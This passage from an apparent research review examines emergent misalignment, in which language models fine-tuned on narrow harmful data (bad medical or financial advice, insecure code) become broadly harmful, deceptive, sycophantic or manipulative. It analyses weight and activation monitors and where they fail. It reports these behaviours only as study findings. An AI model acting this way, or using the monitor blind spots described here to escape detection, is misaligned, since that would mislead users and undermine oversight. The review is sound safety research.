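None of these measurements covers the medical, financial or sports organisms, so the first-order formula may not predict their answers well. That uncertainty doesn't help the inference from separation to containment. Both small models above are exactly linear in their weights, so the counterexamples involve no approximation. For a real network there is also an exact version of the formula, provided its outputs vary smoothly with the weights:

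f(x; θ_pre + τ) − f(x; θ_pre) = ∫₀¹ J(x; θ_pre + sτ)τ ds

Here s runs from 0 to 1 as the weights move in a straight line from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, and the Jacobian changes along the way. Containment requires this integral to be close to zero on every outside prompt. The angle to another fine-tune doesn't appear in the integral either.

Nonlinearity adds another way for containment to fail, because two updates that are contained separately may not be contained when merged. Suppose a model computes f(x) = abx and both weights start at zero. Adding 1 to either weight alone changes nothing, because the other is still zero. Adding 1 to both changes the output from 0 to x, so merging these two orthogonal updates changes the model's behavior on every nonzero input. Testing each fine-tune separately would not reveal this.

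### Different layers, one residual stream

A transformer resembles the model f(x) = (a + b)x because all its layers add their results to the same residual stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) writes one block of the network as h + W₂F(h), where h is the incoming stream, F(h) is what the block computes from h, and W₂ is the matrix that writes the result back to the stream. Updating W₂ by ΔW adds ΔW F(h) to the stream.

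Consider the simplest possible adapter, with rank 1. Its update is ΔW = uvᵀ, and on a layer input z(x) it contributes

ΔW z(x) = (v · z(x)) u

The vector v determines how strongly the adapter acts on a given prompt, and u determines the direction it pushes in. This direction is the same for every prompt, apart from its sign.

Suppose one fine-tune puts such an adapter in layer 10 and another puts one in layer 30, both with the same u. The two updates change different weights, so their cosine is zero, but both push the residual stream along u. If u makes later layers produce harmful answers, both fine-tunes promote them on every prompt where v · z(x) is large enough and has the right sign. Their effects match less exactly than in the two-weight model, because layers 11 to 30 can transform what layer 10 added before the second adapter acts.

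This can also happen within one layer. For two LoRA adapters, the dot product of the full updates is

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The A matrices read from the layer's input and the B matrices write to its output. If the rows of A₁ are orthogonal to those of A₂, the dot product is zero even if B₁ and B₂ are identical. The adapters then respond to different features of the input but write along the same output directions, and an ordinary prompt may well contain both features. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) makes this point about training methods that penalize overlap between the A matrices alone, since even perfect orthogonality there leaves the adapters free to interfere through B.

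Whether a weight update changes a layer's output depends on the inputs the layer receives. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) collects the layer's inputs on examples from one task as the rows of a matrix H₁. Ideally, a second adapter would leave the layer's output on these inputs unchanged by satisfying A₂H₁ᵀ = 0, which means that its matrix A₂ maps each of them to zero. The method makes this product small, though not exactly zero, before training.

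For containment, the matrix would need a row for every token of every prompt outside the domain. Such varied inputs would probably span the layer's whole input space, in which case only A = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, and that removes the adapter. A working adapter could then be contained only approximately at its own layer. Later layers may still cancel its output or be unaffected by it, since many small perturbations have little effect on a network, but confirming this would require tests on prompts outside the domain.

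This makes it less surprising that a single rank-1 adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter has one output direction, which it scales by one number per token. For the model to give bad advice only about medicine, the adapter's input vector v would have to respond to medical prompts and almost nothing else, but training only on medical prompts never penalizes it for responding to others.

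### Experiments with orthogonal adapters

If orthogonality in the weights protected other behavior, making updates more orthogonal should reduce the damage they do. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested this by teaching Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, such as a metal that melts when cooled, each with its own adapter. In one version, a penalty pushed each new adapter's A matrix toward orthogonality with the earlier ones. This cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit over three runs. The penalty had little overlap to remove, since the average was already close to zero without it.

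The choice of training data mattered far more. When O'Neill and colleagues taught every fact by repeating one statement, accuracy on the earlier facts fell to 1% by the end, compared with 46% when they used 24 varied examples per fact. Further tests showed that accuracy on a fact depended on how they had taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught that fact itself. The repeated statements also produced longer updates, which may explain part of the difference.

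Many of the wrong answers were small-scale failures of containment, in which an adapter trained on one sentence about one invented thing had changed the answers to questions about other things. Of the 327 wrong answers collected about facts that the repetition-trained model could no longer use at all, 69% gave content from a fact the model had learned later.

Zhang and colleagues found that orthogonal adapters for an image generator combined no more cleanly than others. Their experiment applied the orthogonality constraint to the adapters' outputs, which are closer to behavior than the angle between two weight files. They had raters judge the pictures and also compared them automatically. Pictures made with and without the constraint, at equal dropout, had a similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same content.

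Zhang and colleagues' experiments on single adapters suggest why the constraint made so little difference. When they randomly dropped up to 90% of an adapter's output coordinates, the generator still drew the right object or character, although image quality fell. The adapter encoded its concept so redundantly that almost any tenth of the coordinates was enough to express it. Giving two adapters separate coordinates therefore doesn't separate their concepts, because each adapter can still express its whole concept in its own share. If language-model adapters are similarly redundant, a harmful trait could survive in many non-overlapping parts of an update.

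In some cases, orthogonal updates do act independently. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that making existing adapters more orthogonal, without using any training data, improved the accuracy of merged models. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) report a clearer example in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, using seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining. They trained an adapter for each model on each of eight image tasks. For the same task, adapters from different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.0002, compared with 0.42 for two training runs on the same model. When each model was given the sum of the six adapters trained for the other models, average accuracy was 59.9%, the same as with no adapter. Adding the model's own adapter to that sum raised accuracy to 90.1%, within 0.3 points of using its own adapter alone.

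Here six near-orthogonal updates had almost no effect. The theory of compartments would predict this, but J(x)τ was probably small because the foreign adapters had been fitted to the internal coordinates of other models and so had little alignment with this model's gradients. That explanation does not apply to a medical adapter and a financial adapter for the same language model, because training fits both to that model's own gradients. Kawamoto and colleagues note that orthogonal parameters do not by themselves imply a small effect on predictions, which is why they measured accuracy separately.

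### What a classifier can read from an adapter

Separation in the weights carries information about training. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) built 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to find out how much. Ten were healthy adapters trained on good answers. Fourteen harmful ones came from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Paul swapped the preferences, so eight of these adapters were trained to favor the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Paul made ten more without training, by computing steering directions from the model's activations and writing them directly into the adapter matrices. The other four came from an earlier pilot.

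Paul described each adapter with features from the singular value decomposition of its updates, which breaks a matrix into directions and their strengths. The features included the size of the update, how evenly its strength was spread across directions, and how closely its main directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier then learned to tell the adapters apart.

The score was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen drifted adapter above a randomly chosen healthy one. Chance is 0.5. The classifier reached 1.00 both in separating healthy from drifted adapters and on all six pairings of adapter types, including harmful against unhelpful preferences, where only the training data differed.

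The test sets had only two to five adapters per class, so a perfect score is easier to reach than it sounds. For harmful versus unhelpful preferences, features from the value matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 1.00. Still, the classifier was right in every comparison, and in a separate analysis of the full weight updates, the largest axis of variation among the DPO adapters also separated the two objectives.

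After training on DPO adapters, the classifier failed completely on steering adapters, rating every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). However, the steering adapters made the model produce incoherent text at every strength Paul tried. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the classifier would also rate a working adapter from an unfamiliar method as healthy, which would be alarming in a safety monitor.

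Paul also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, and they identified the training objective with perfect accuracy at every layer. Paul then compared each probe's direction with the main output directions of the weight update in the same layer, and the highest cosine similarity was about 0.098. Paul's explanation is that the weights record what training changed, while activations show the effect of those weights on a particular input after many nonlinear steps.

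The low cosine is consistent with the role of J(x) above, but it was likely in any case because the two sets of vectors use different coordinates. The adapters modified query and value matrices, whose output directions lie in the attention layer's query and value spaces, while the probes read hidden states. The low cosine therefore does not rule out a close relationship between weights and activations.

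To measure behavior, Paul gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted how often they complied. Healthy adapters complied 11.2% of the time on average, those trained on harmful preferences 26.6%, and those trained on unhelpful preferences 15.3%. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's drift score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Most of that correlation came from the difference between healthy adapters, which scored around 0.001, and DPO adapters, which scored around 0.999, with few scores in between.

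The drift score was therefore almost the same for adapters that had become clearly more compliant and those that had hardly changed on this test. In an earlier pilot, Paul had found that summary statistics such as update length came within 4% of the healthy average after 600 training steps, when behavior differed most. The 330 instructions test roughly what the harmful preferences had taught, so a correlation with them does not show how the models answer ordinary questions on other subjects. The study supports the claim that one can tell from a model's weights what it was trained to do, but it did not test how far the effect of that training spreads.

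### Finding a trait before the model shows it

Contrastive weight steering is the best case for reading behavior from weights. The method starts with a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. Researchers use a system prompt to make the model answer a narrow set of simple questions sycophantically, and another to make it answer in the opposite way. They remove the system prompts and fine-tune the model once on each set of answers, giving weights θ₊ and θ₋. The contrastive vector is

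w = θ₊ − θ₋

Subtracting one fine-tune's weights from the other's cancels much of what they share, such as answer format, and leaves mostly the trait. Adding a scaled copy of this difference, w, to a model's weights increases the trait, and subtracting it reduces the trait.

The method's developers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a direction to the residual stream while the model runs. On sycophancy tests far from the training questions, activation steering was weak, while weight steering changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. In another test, the developers used a narrow set of blatantly harmful examples to steer a model toward refusing harmful requests. The model had learned in training never to refuse math questions. Weight steering made it refuse harmful requests phrased as math problems too, but activation steering with the same examples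 did not.

The vectors can also be used for monitoring. The developers built vectors for "evil" behavior and computed their cosine similarity with the task vectors of other fine-tunes. With a few exceptions, they could use these similarities to predict which fine-tunes came from datasets that cause emergent misalignment and which came from control datasets, without needing any misaligned answers from the model under test.

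Inspecting weights has an advantage over testing outputs, which depends on asking the right questions. Weights can also carry information about a model's broad character, not just its training subject. If a model is fine-tuned on medical advice and its weight update points toward a general "evil" vector, the model deserves suspicion even if all its answers so far have been harmless.

The developers note that they studied simple, controlled tasks and checked for side effects mostly with narrow multiple-choice questions. They question how useful a single, possibly unreliable number would be in practice. They add that the monitor might detect only the kinds of misalignment that people already know how to demonstrate, and that it would miss misbehavior that comes from flexible reasoning while the model runs rather than from a trait that training has strengthened.

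Even a perfect detector would leave open whether an update changes behavior on outside prompts. The cosine between τ and w depends only on those two vectors, while containment depends on J(x)τ for every outside prompt. In the model with medical features (1, 1) and other features (1, −1), take a detector vector at equal angles to the updates (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its cosine with each is 0.92, so it flags both equally, although (1, 1) is contained and (1, 0) changes every answer. In the model f(x) = (a + b)x, a detector built from (1, 0) gives the update (0, 1) a score of zero, although the two updates have identical effects.

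A high score can still count as evidence against containment if the detector vector is known to change behavior widely. A low score is much weaker evidence for containment, because other weights may produce the same trait. Contrastive steering works only because containment fails, since its developers train on a narrow set of questions and rely on the resulting vector to change answers to very different questions.

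A monitor can come closer to showing which prompts a weight update affects by combining the weights with the activations on each prompt. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes the main directions of a weight update and measures how closely the activations on each new input align with them. It flags an input when the alignment falls outside the usual range. Like containment, this measurement depends on the prompt, but it covers only the prompts that someone runs.

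*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) tracks the model's activations, rather than its weights, along seven directions related to alignment. Across 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, the monitors missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and falsely flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. On a fourth dataset, harmless fine-tuning also caused large shifts in the activations, so the size of the shift didn't indicate danger. Only the pattern of changes across all seven directions distinguished dangerous runs from harmless ones.

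## How far the misbehavior spreads and whether fine-tunes share an internal cause

After narrow fine-tuning, answers to some unrelated prompts go wrong far more often than answers to others. In the small model with two features, an update's effect on a prompt outside the training set depended on how much that prompt's features overlapped with those of the training prompts. If language models behave similarly, the model's activations before fine-tuning should indicate which answers are most likely to go wrong.

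### Misbehavior fades with distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 12 fine-tunes of six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The training data were insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Eight questions are too few to measure a trend, so they sampled 2,000 real user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept the 822 for which a small model told to be evil gave a clearly evil answer.

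For each prompt x, they recorded the original model's residual stream h(x) at the last token of the prompt, in a middle layer. They averaged the same activations over the training prompts to get a central point μ, and defined the prompt's distance from the training data as

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

A judge model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil the farther the prompt was from the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over the 12 fine-tunes, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

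This figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, grouped them into bins of up to 20 and correlated the bin averages, which smooths out most of the variation between individual prompts. They also report the best layer for each model, although many other layers show the same trend.

A prompt's distance from the training data partly reflects how open-ended the prompt is. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts lay closer to the training data, and they also leave more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the insecure-code results, where it wasn't strongly related to distance.

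Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight usual questions, which barely changes their meaning. The average evilness score still varied by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12), while a direction fitted to the evilness scores predicted them better (0.53 to 0.75). A question that is far from the training data and gets a safe answer may therefore get a harmful one after a trivial edit.

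The misbehavior is concentrated near the training data, which partly supports the theory of compartments. But it declines gradually with distance from that data, with no cutoff, and these prompts came from ordinary users asking about many topics. How close a prompt is to the training data also depends on how the model represents the prompt, which developers can't tell from a dataset's label.

### The task matters more than the subject

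People usually name a dataset after its subject, such as medicine. Most earlier tests of spread likewise changed the subject but still asked for advice, according to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. The paper varies subject and task separately, crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). The researchers wrote 4,100 training prompts with bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on one combination at a time and tested it on all 12.

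Misalignment spread fairly evenly across subjects but much less evenly across tasks. It was usually highest when the test task matched the training task. For example, models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned on tutoring prompts in every subject than models trained on bad critiques. Misalignment also transferred strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user directly what to do.

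Subject and task are hard to separate in English, so the researchers repeated the experiment in an artificial language. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on prompts that encode a random walk through a set of hidden steps. The subject determines which steps are available and how they connect, and the task determines which steps the answer must give, such as the last one. Each task has two valid answers, one arbitrarily labeled aligned and the other misaligned. After training on the misaligned answer for one subject and task, the model also gave it for other subjects when the task stayed the same. Changing the task sharply reduced this transfer, even between similar subjects. Nothing in this language is harmful, so the result concerns how fine-tuning generalizes and doesn't directly explain why harmful behavior in particular spreads.

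In a second artificial language, the misaligned answer spread most widely from the tasks that the model had learned best. This result is tentative because it covers only six tasks, but it is worrying because more capable models have learned more tasks well.

The format of the training data also affects how far the misbehavior spreads. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code-completion requests with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and datasets they tried, the code format produced on average 52.5% less broad misalignment than the advice or chat format.

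These results support the suspicion that the medical organism learned something closer to "advice" than to "medicine". A containment test that covers 50 new subjects but asks only for summaries would miss much of the spread. A low rate on summaries may also reflect a lack of opportunity, since a request to summarize a passage of mathematics, for example, leaves almost no room for a coherent misaligned reply. A judge rated how much room each prompt in the grid left for such a reply, without seeing any answers, and prompts with more room drew more misaligned answers.

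### Activations shift alike on training and test prompts

Zhang and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifts the activations of 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models at the last token of training prompts and of unrelated ones. From the training prompts alone, they computed the average shift and the 128 directions that best described the variation around it. Using these, they reconstructed the shifts on the unrelated prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. For comparison, 128 random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space would reconstruct a typical vector with a cosine similarity of about √(128/5120), or 0.16.

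They also measured how much of each unrelated prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts' activations before fine-tuning. Prompts with more overlap shifted more like the training prompts after fine-tuning. At layer 32 of 64, a curve fitted to this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%.

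Together with the distance result, this plausibly explains how far the misbehavior spreads. Training changes how the model responds to one kind of prompt, and the more similarly the model already represents another prompt, the more its response to that prompt changes in the same way.

The evidence comes from three combinations of model, training data and questions, all using LoRA and one model family. None included a harmless fine-tune for comparison. A harmless fine-tune might shift activations just as consistently, because any training on uniform answers teaches a common format and tone. The shift on a prompt outside the training data could also point in the same direction as the training shifts but be too small to change the answer.

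### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on bad medical advice would change a model's answers about other subjects. In the first, the model internally represents what kind of author is writing, because the same author tends to show the same traits across subjects. Competent but harmful answers are evidence of a reckless author, so training on them changes the assumed author on every subject. In the second, the spread is a by-product of optimization, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behavior.

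Nadaf looked for a representation of a text's writer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, without further fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. It then read the answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as carefully cautious. The words of the answer were identical both times, so the difference in the residual stream over those words reflects how the prompt described the writer.

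Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Pooling 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors per domain, and a singular value decomposition reduced them to the four main directions. Write these as the columns of a matrix U. The overlap between two domains a and b is

overlap = ‖UₐᵀU_b‖² / 4

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two random subspaces of rank 4 in 5,120 dimensions have an average overlap of 4/5120, or 0.00078. The average across the four domains was 0.513, which is 657 times as high. Code, the subject furthest from ordinary advice, overlapped with the others about as much as they did with each other.

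The ratio of 657 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any consistent contrast between system prompts would produce overlap far above the random level. Nadaf built control subspaces the same way from contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, and in topic. Across domains, the style subspaces had an overlap of 0.801 and the topic subspaces 0.455, or roughly 1,000 and 580 times the random level.

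A more informative test is whether "reckless author" is just a writing style. Nadaf combined the four domains into one shared persona subspace and compared it with the shared style subspace. They overlapped by 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. The overlap with topic was 0.097. The two persona descriptions therefore differ in something other than style, although other descriptions could have separated persona from style differently.

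Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment from forming. This shows that the subspace affects behavior, which its presence across domains would not establish on its own. Nadaf started from a released chat model, so the experiment can't show whether pretraining or later alignment training created the subspace.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models using a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. It breaks activations down into many features, which people can often interpret and only a few of which are active at a time. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single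 feature in an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did, so format matters here too.

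### What the first training step already does

If the route from narrow data to broad misbehavior exists before fine-tuning, the first training step should already use it. For each of a set of unrelated questions q, Nadaf fixed one misaligned answer a⁺ and one aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, and defined the margin

M(θ) = log p(a⁺ | q; θ) − log p(a⁻ | q; θ)

A rising margin M means the misaligned answer is becoming more likely relative to the aligned one. The first step of Adam, the usual training algorithm, moves each weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the training loss L, which gives the update direction u = −sign(∇L). The dot product of u with the gradient of M is the rate at which the margin would change along u.

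This is the measure that separated insecure code from its educational version. The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared.

Most of the effect did not depend on the data being bad. The average cosine between the step and the margin's gradient was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary harmless chat, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. Nadaf found that training on any of the real text tested initially favored the misaligned answers, but could not identify why. Even the first step of a harmless fine-tune shifts the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions, which is a small demonstration of how hard containment is.

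Nadaf also took the weight updates of the finished medical, financial and sports organisms, rescaled them to the same length as a first training step, and computed the same dot product at the starting weights. The result was five to seven times lower than for the first step on insecure code, and lower than for harmless chat. Ranking updates by this first-order measure would therefore rate ordinary chat data as more dangerous than three models known to be broadly misaligned. For these organisms, the linear approximation at the starting weights is a poor guide to behavior.

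### Three organisms, one shift and some of the same attention heads

The same three organisms look much more alike in their activations. Nadaf measured how closely their activation shifts agreed after removing one common direction from all of them. They scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means the same direction, and scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers measured. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11.

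The agreement also appeared in the probabilities of answers. Training on financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats (natural-log units), and training on medical advice raised the margin on financial questions by 11. Only this pair had enough test questions for the comparison.

Random adapters are a better control than random vectors because they pass through the same network, but they are untrained. Adapters trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would be a stronger control because they would share the advice format without the harm. Until someone runs that comparison, part of the 0.90 may reflect the format.

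Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They trained three small models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three subjects. Each layer of these models has 16 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another and add their results to the residual stream. For each fine-tuned model, they found a misalignment direction by averaging the difference in activations between 50 misaligned and 50 aligned answers. They then copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misalignment direction.

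They ranked 368 heads in this way for each model. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. If the three top-five lists were random and independent, they would share about 0.001 heads on average.

To test whether these heads affect behavior, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. They sampled 16 answers to each of nine unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if its coherence was at least 70. The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets of other heads from the same layers.

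| Training data | Broad misalignment rate, nine questions | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter in all three models, though much less in the medical one. Replacing them didn't lower coherence.

In the last experiment, Haseeb and Tahir swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tuned models. They measured how much of the target model's own preference for fixed misaligned answers the swapped-in outputs restored, where 1 means all of it. The averages for the six swaps ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. For example, outputs from the sports model's heads fully restored the preference in the medical model, while those from the medical model's heads restored only part of it in the financial model.

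This is a direct sign of a shared route, but it rests on nine test questions and one training run per subject. Because the medical model wrote all the fixed answers, the test could favor whatever the other models have in common with it. The relevant weight changes may also be outside these heads, since a head's output depends on its input from earlier layers. Three quite different weight updates could therefore produce the same change in the heads' output.

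### Where the common direction breaks down

The three organisms in these comparisons all learned from short, confident answers to people seeking advice, so they have more in common than harm. Li and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained an influential earlier result. By their account, Soligo and colleagues had found cosines mostly above 0.8 between the misalignment directions of different fine-tunes.

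A repeat of the comparison used more varied training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had one of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the medical direction had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the direction from a model trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical content in code format. A conversational format seems to make two directions similar even when only one dataset contains dangerous advice.

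Li and colleagues also tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on medical advice. On the evaluation questions of Betley and colleagues, 4.48% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The comparison has no matched random control, so the increase may not be specific to that direction. The result does show that removing a direction taken from one misaligned model can fail to reduce misalignment in another, or even increase it.

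In an unfinished study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, Hunter goes further and argues that several independent mechanisms are involved. Hunter compared steering vectors for misbehavior from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that the vectors formed three clusters. The cosine similarity was 0.853 between the vectors from two medical models from different research groups, 0.746 between those from the finance and sports models, and 0.412 between those from models trained on profanity and on malicious answers. The average medical direction and the average profanity-and-malice direction were 100 degrees apart.

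Hunter's own steering experiment complicates this conclusion. Vectors from the profanity and malice models were 57% to 64% effective on the medical, financial and sports models, despite being nearly orthogonal to some of those models' vectors. Vectors from the medical, financial and sports models were only 12% to 15% effective on the profanity and malice models. As with weights, two orthogonal activation directions can lead to similar answers, because later layers process whatever an earlier layer adds. Each condition had one training run, and the clusters partly coincide with who trained the models.

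Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that how similar two fine-tunes look depends on the measure. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whatever the prompt, and two vectors can look similar just because both contain a lot of those dominant directions. They corrected for this by whitening, which rescales the space so that ordinary variation is the same in every direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, the financial and sports directions had a cosine similarity of 0.57 before whitening and 0.04 after it.

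| Pair of fine-tunes | Li and colleagues, Olmo, unwhitened | Drake and Eberstadt, Qwen2.5, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The two studies disagree about which fine-tunes are most alike. They used different models, training methods and measures, so the table can't show which of these differences matters most. But the disagreement means that a high unwhitened cosine between two advice models is weak evidence of a common cause.

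The low whitened similarities between datasets reflect real differences rather than noise. When Drake and Eberstadt retrained on insecure code with different random seeds, the resulting directions had whitened cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other. The cosines between datasets are far lower, though all are above the level for a harmless control direction. They conclude that the misalignment directions form a partly shared subspace in which each dataset mostly has its own direction. Consistent with this, removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce its misbehavior.

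### One bad persona, or several kinds of damage

Fine-tunes misbehave in different ways, which is also evidence against a single evil persona. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. They excluded test items on the same subject as the training data. Matching controls trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no effect. Models with nearly the same misalignment rate on the usual eight questions could have very different profiles across the eight behaviors. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

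Fine-tuned models also differ in how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six narrow subjects. Of the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some rated themselves as misaligned, while others identified as aligned AI systems.

Another proposal, from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), is that fine-tuning damages the model's handling of personas in general, alongside a shift toward darker characters. A model trained on insecure code had fewer effective persona directions than the original model or one trained on secure code, especially in the last layers.

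Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation on other grounds. They reason that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil persona, a fine-tuned model should resemble an ordinary model told to be evil. Across the 2,000 unfiltered prompts, evilness in four insecure-code models fell with distance from the training data (average correlation −0.75). The average correlation was −0.08 for the original models with an evil system prompt.

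That average combines very different correlations for the four prompted models (−0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and +0.69). The −0.66 is Olmo's, and it is as strong as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. Distance predicts the misbehavior of all four fine-tuned models, which is good evidence against a uniform persona switch. It doesn't rule out a persona that is expressed more strongly on some prompts than others, a pattern that an author representation like Nadaf's could also produce.

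### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The training method can also determine whether misbehavior spreads. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 6,000 insecure-code examples with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. On the eight usual questions, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA training, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. Each rate is based on 3,200 answers from four training runs. The totals include incoherent answers, which makes the rates slightly lower than in most studies. Misalignment also stayed near zero in one of the four LoRA runs.

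Chris Cundy of the research organization FAR.AI had proposed a reason for such a difference a year earlier. A low-rank update may be too constrained to add a new, specialized skill, so the easiest way to produce insecure code would be to strengthen an existing trait that leads to it, such as malice. A less constrained update can add the skill without strengthening the trait.

If that is right, misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks, because a very low-rank adapter can't learn anything new and a very high-rank one comes close to full fine-tuning. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on a coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. Misalignment rose until about rank 50, then fell. But the rates were only around 2%, two questions accounted for most of the effect, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks. In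 Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the rate on the eight questions fell steadily, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Both studies found less misbehavior at high ranks than at intermediate ones, but only Cundy also found less at very low ranks. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Drake and Eberstadt found low rates at every rank, so the pattern doesn't hold across even one model family.

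Measurements of the weights partly supported the idea. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each weight update writes to the residual stream along the misalignment direction, relative to an update of the same size with no preferred direction. The ratio was 3.7 for LoRA on insecure code, 1.7 for LoRA on secure code, and about 1.4 for full fine-tuning on either. However, the contrast disappeared when they used a misalignment direction built without answers from their own fine-tuned models.

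Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misbehavior from spreading. For models trained on bad medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt measured misalignment rates of 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning on the same eight questions. Li and colleagues list full fine-tuning for all 12 of their models, including versions of Qwen3.5-27B, Olmo and Gemma trained on insecure code. Their four insecure-code models averaged 27.7 out of 100 for evilness on ordinary user prompts, compared with 49.9 for the original models when told to be evil. The near-zero rate in Qwen2.5-32B therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, data and method.

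Even that model's change in behavior wasn't contained to programming. It answered many general questions with code, such as a Python function in response to a question about its wishes. Among four recipes for full fine-tuning, the one that produced the most prose still gave coherent prose in only 429 of 800 answers. A judge looking for harmful opinions would flag few of the code answers.

### What partial sharing implies

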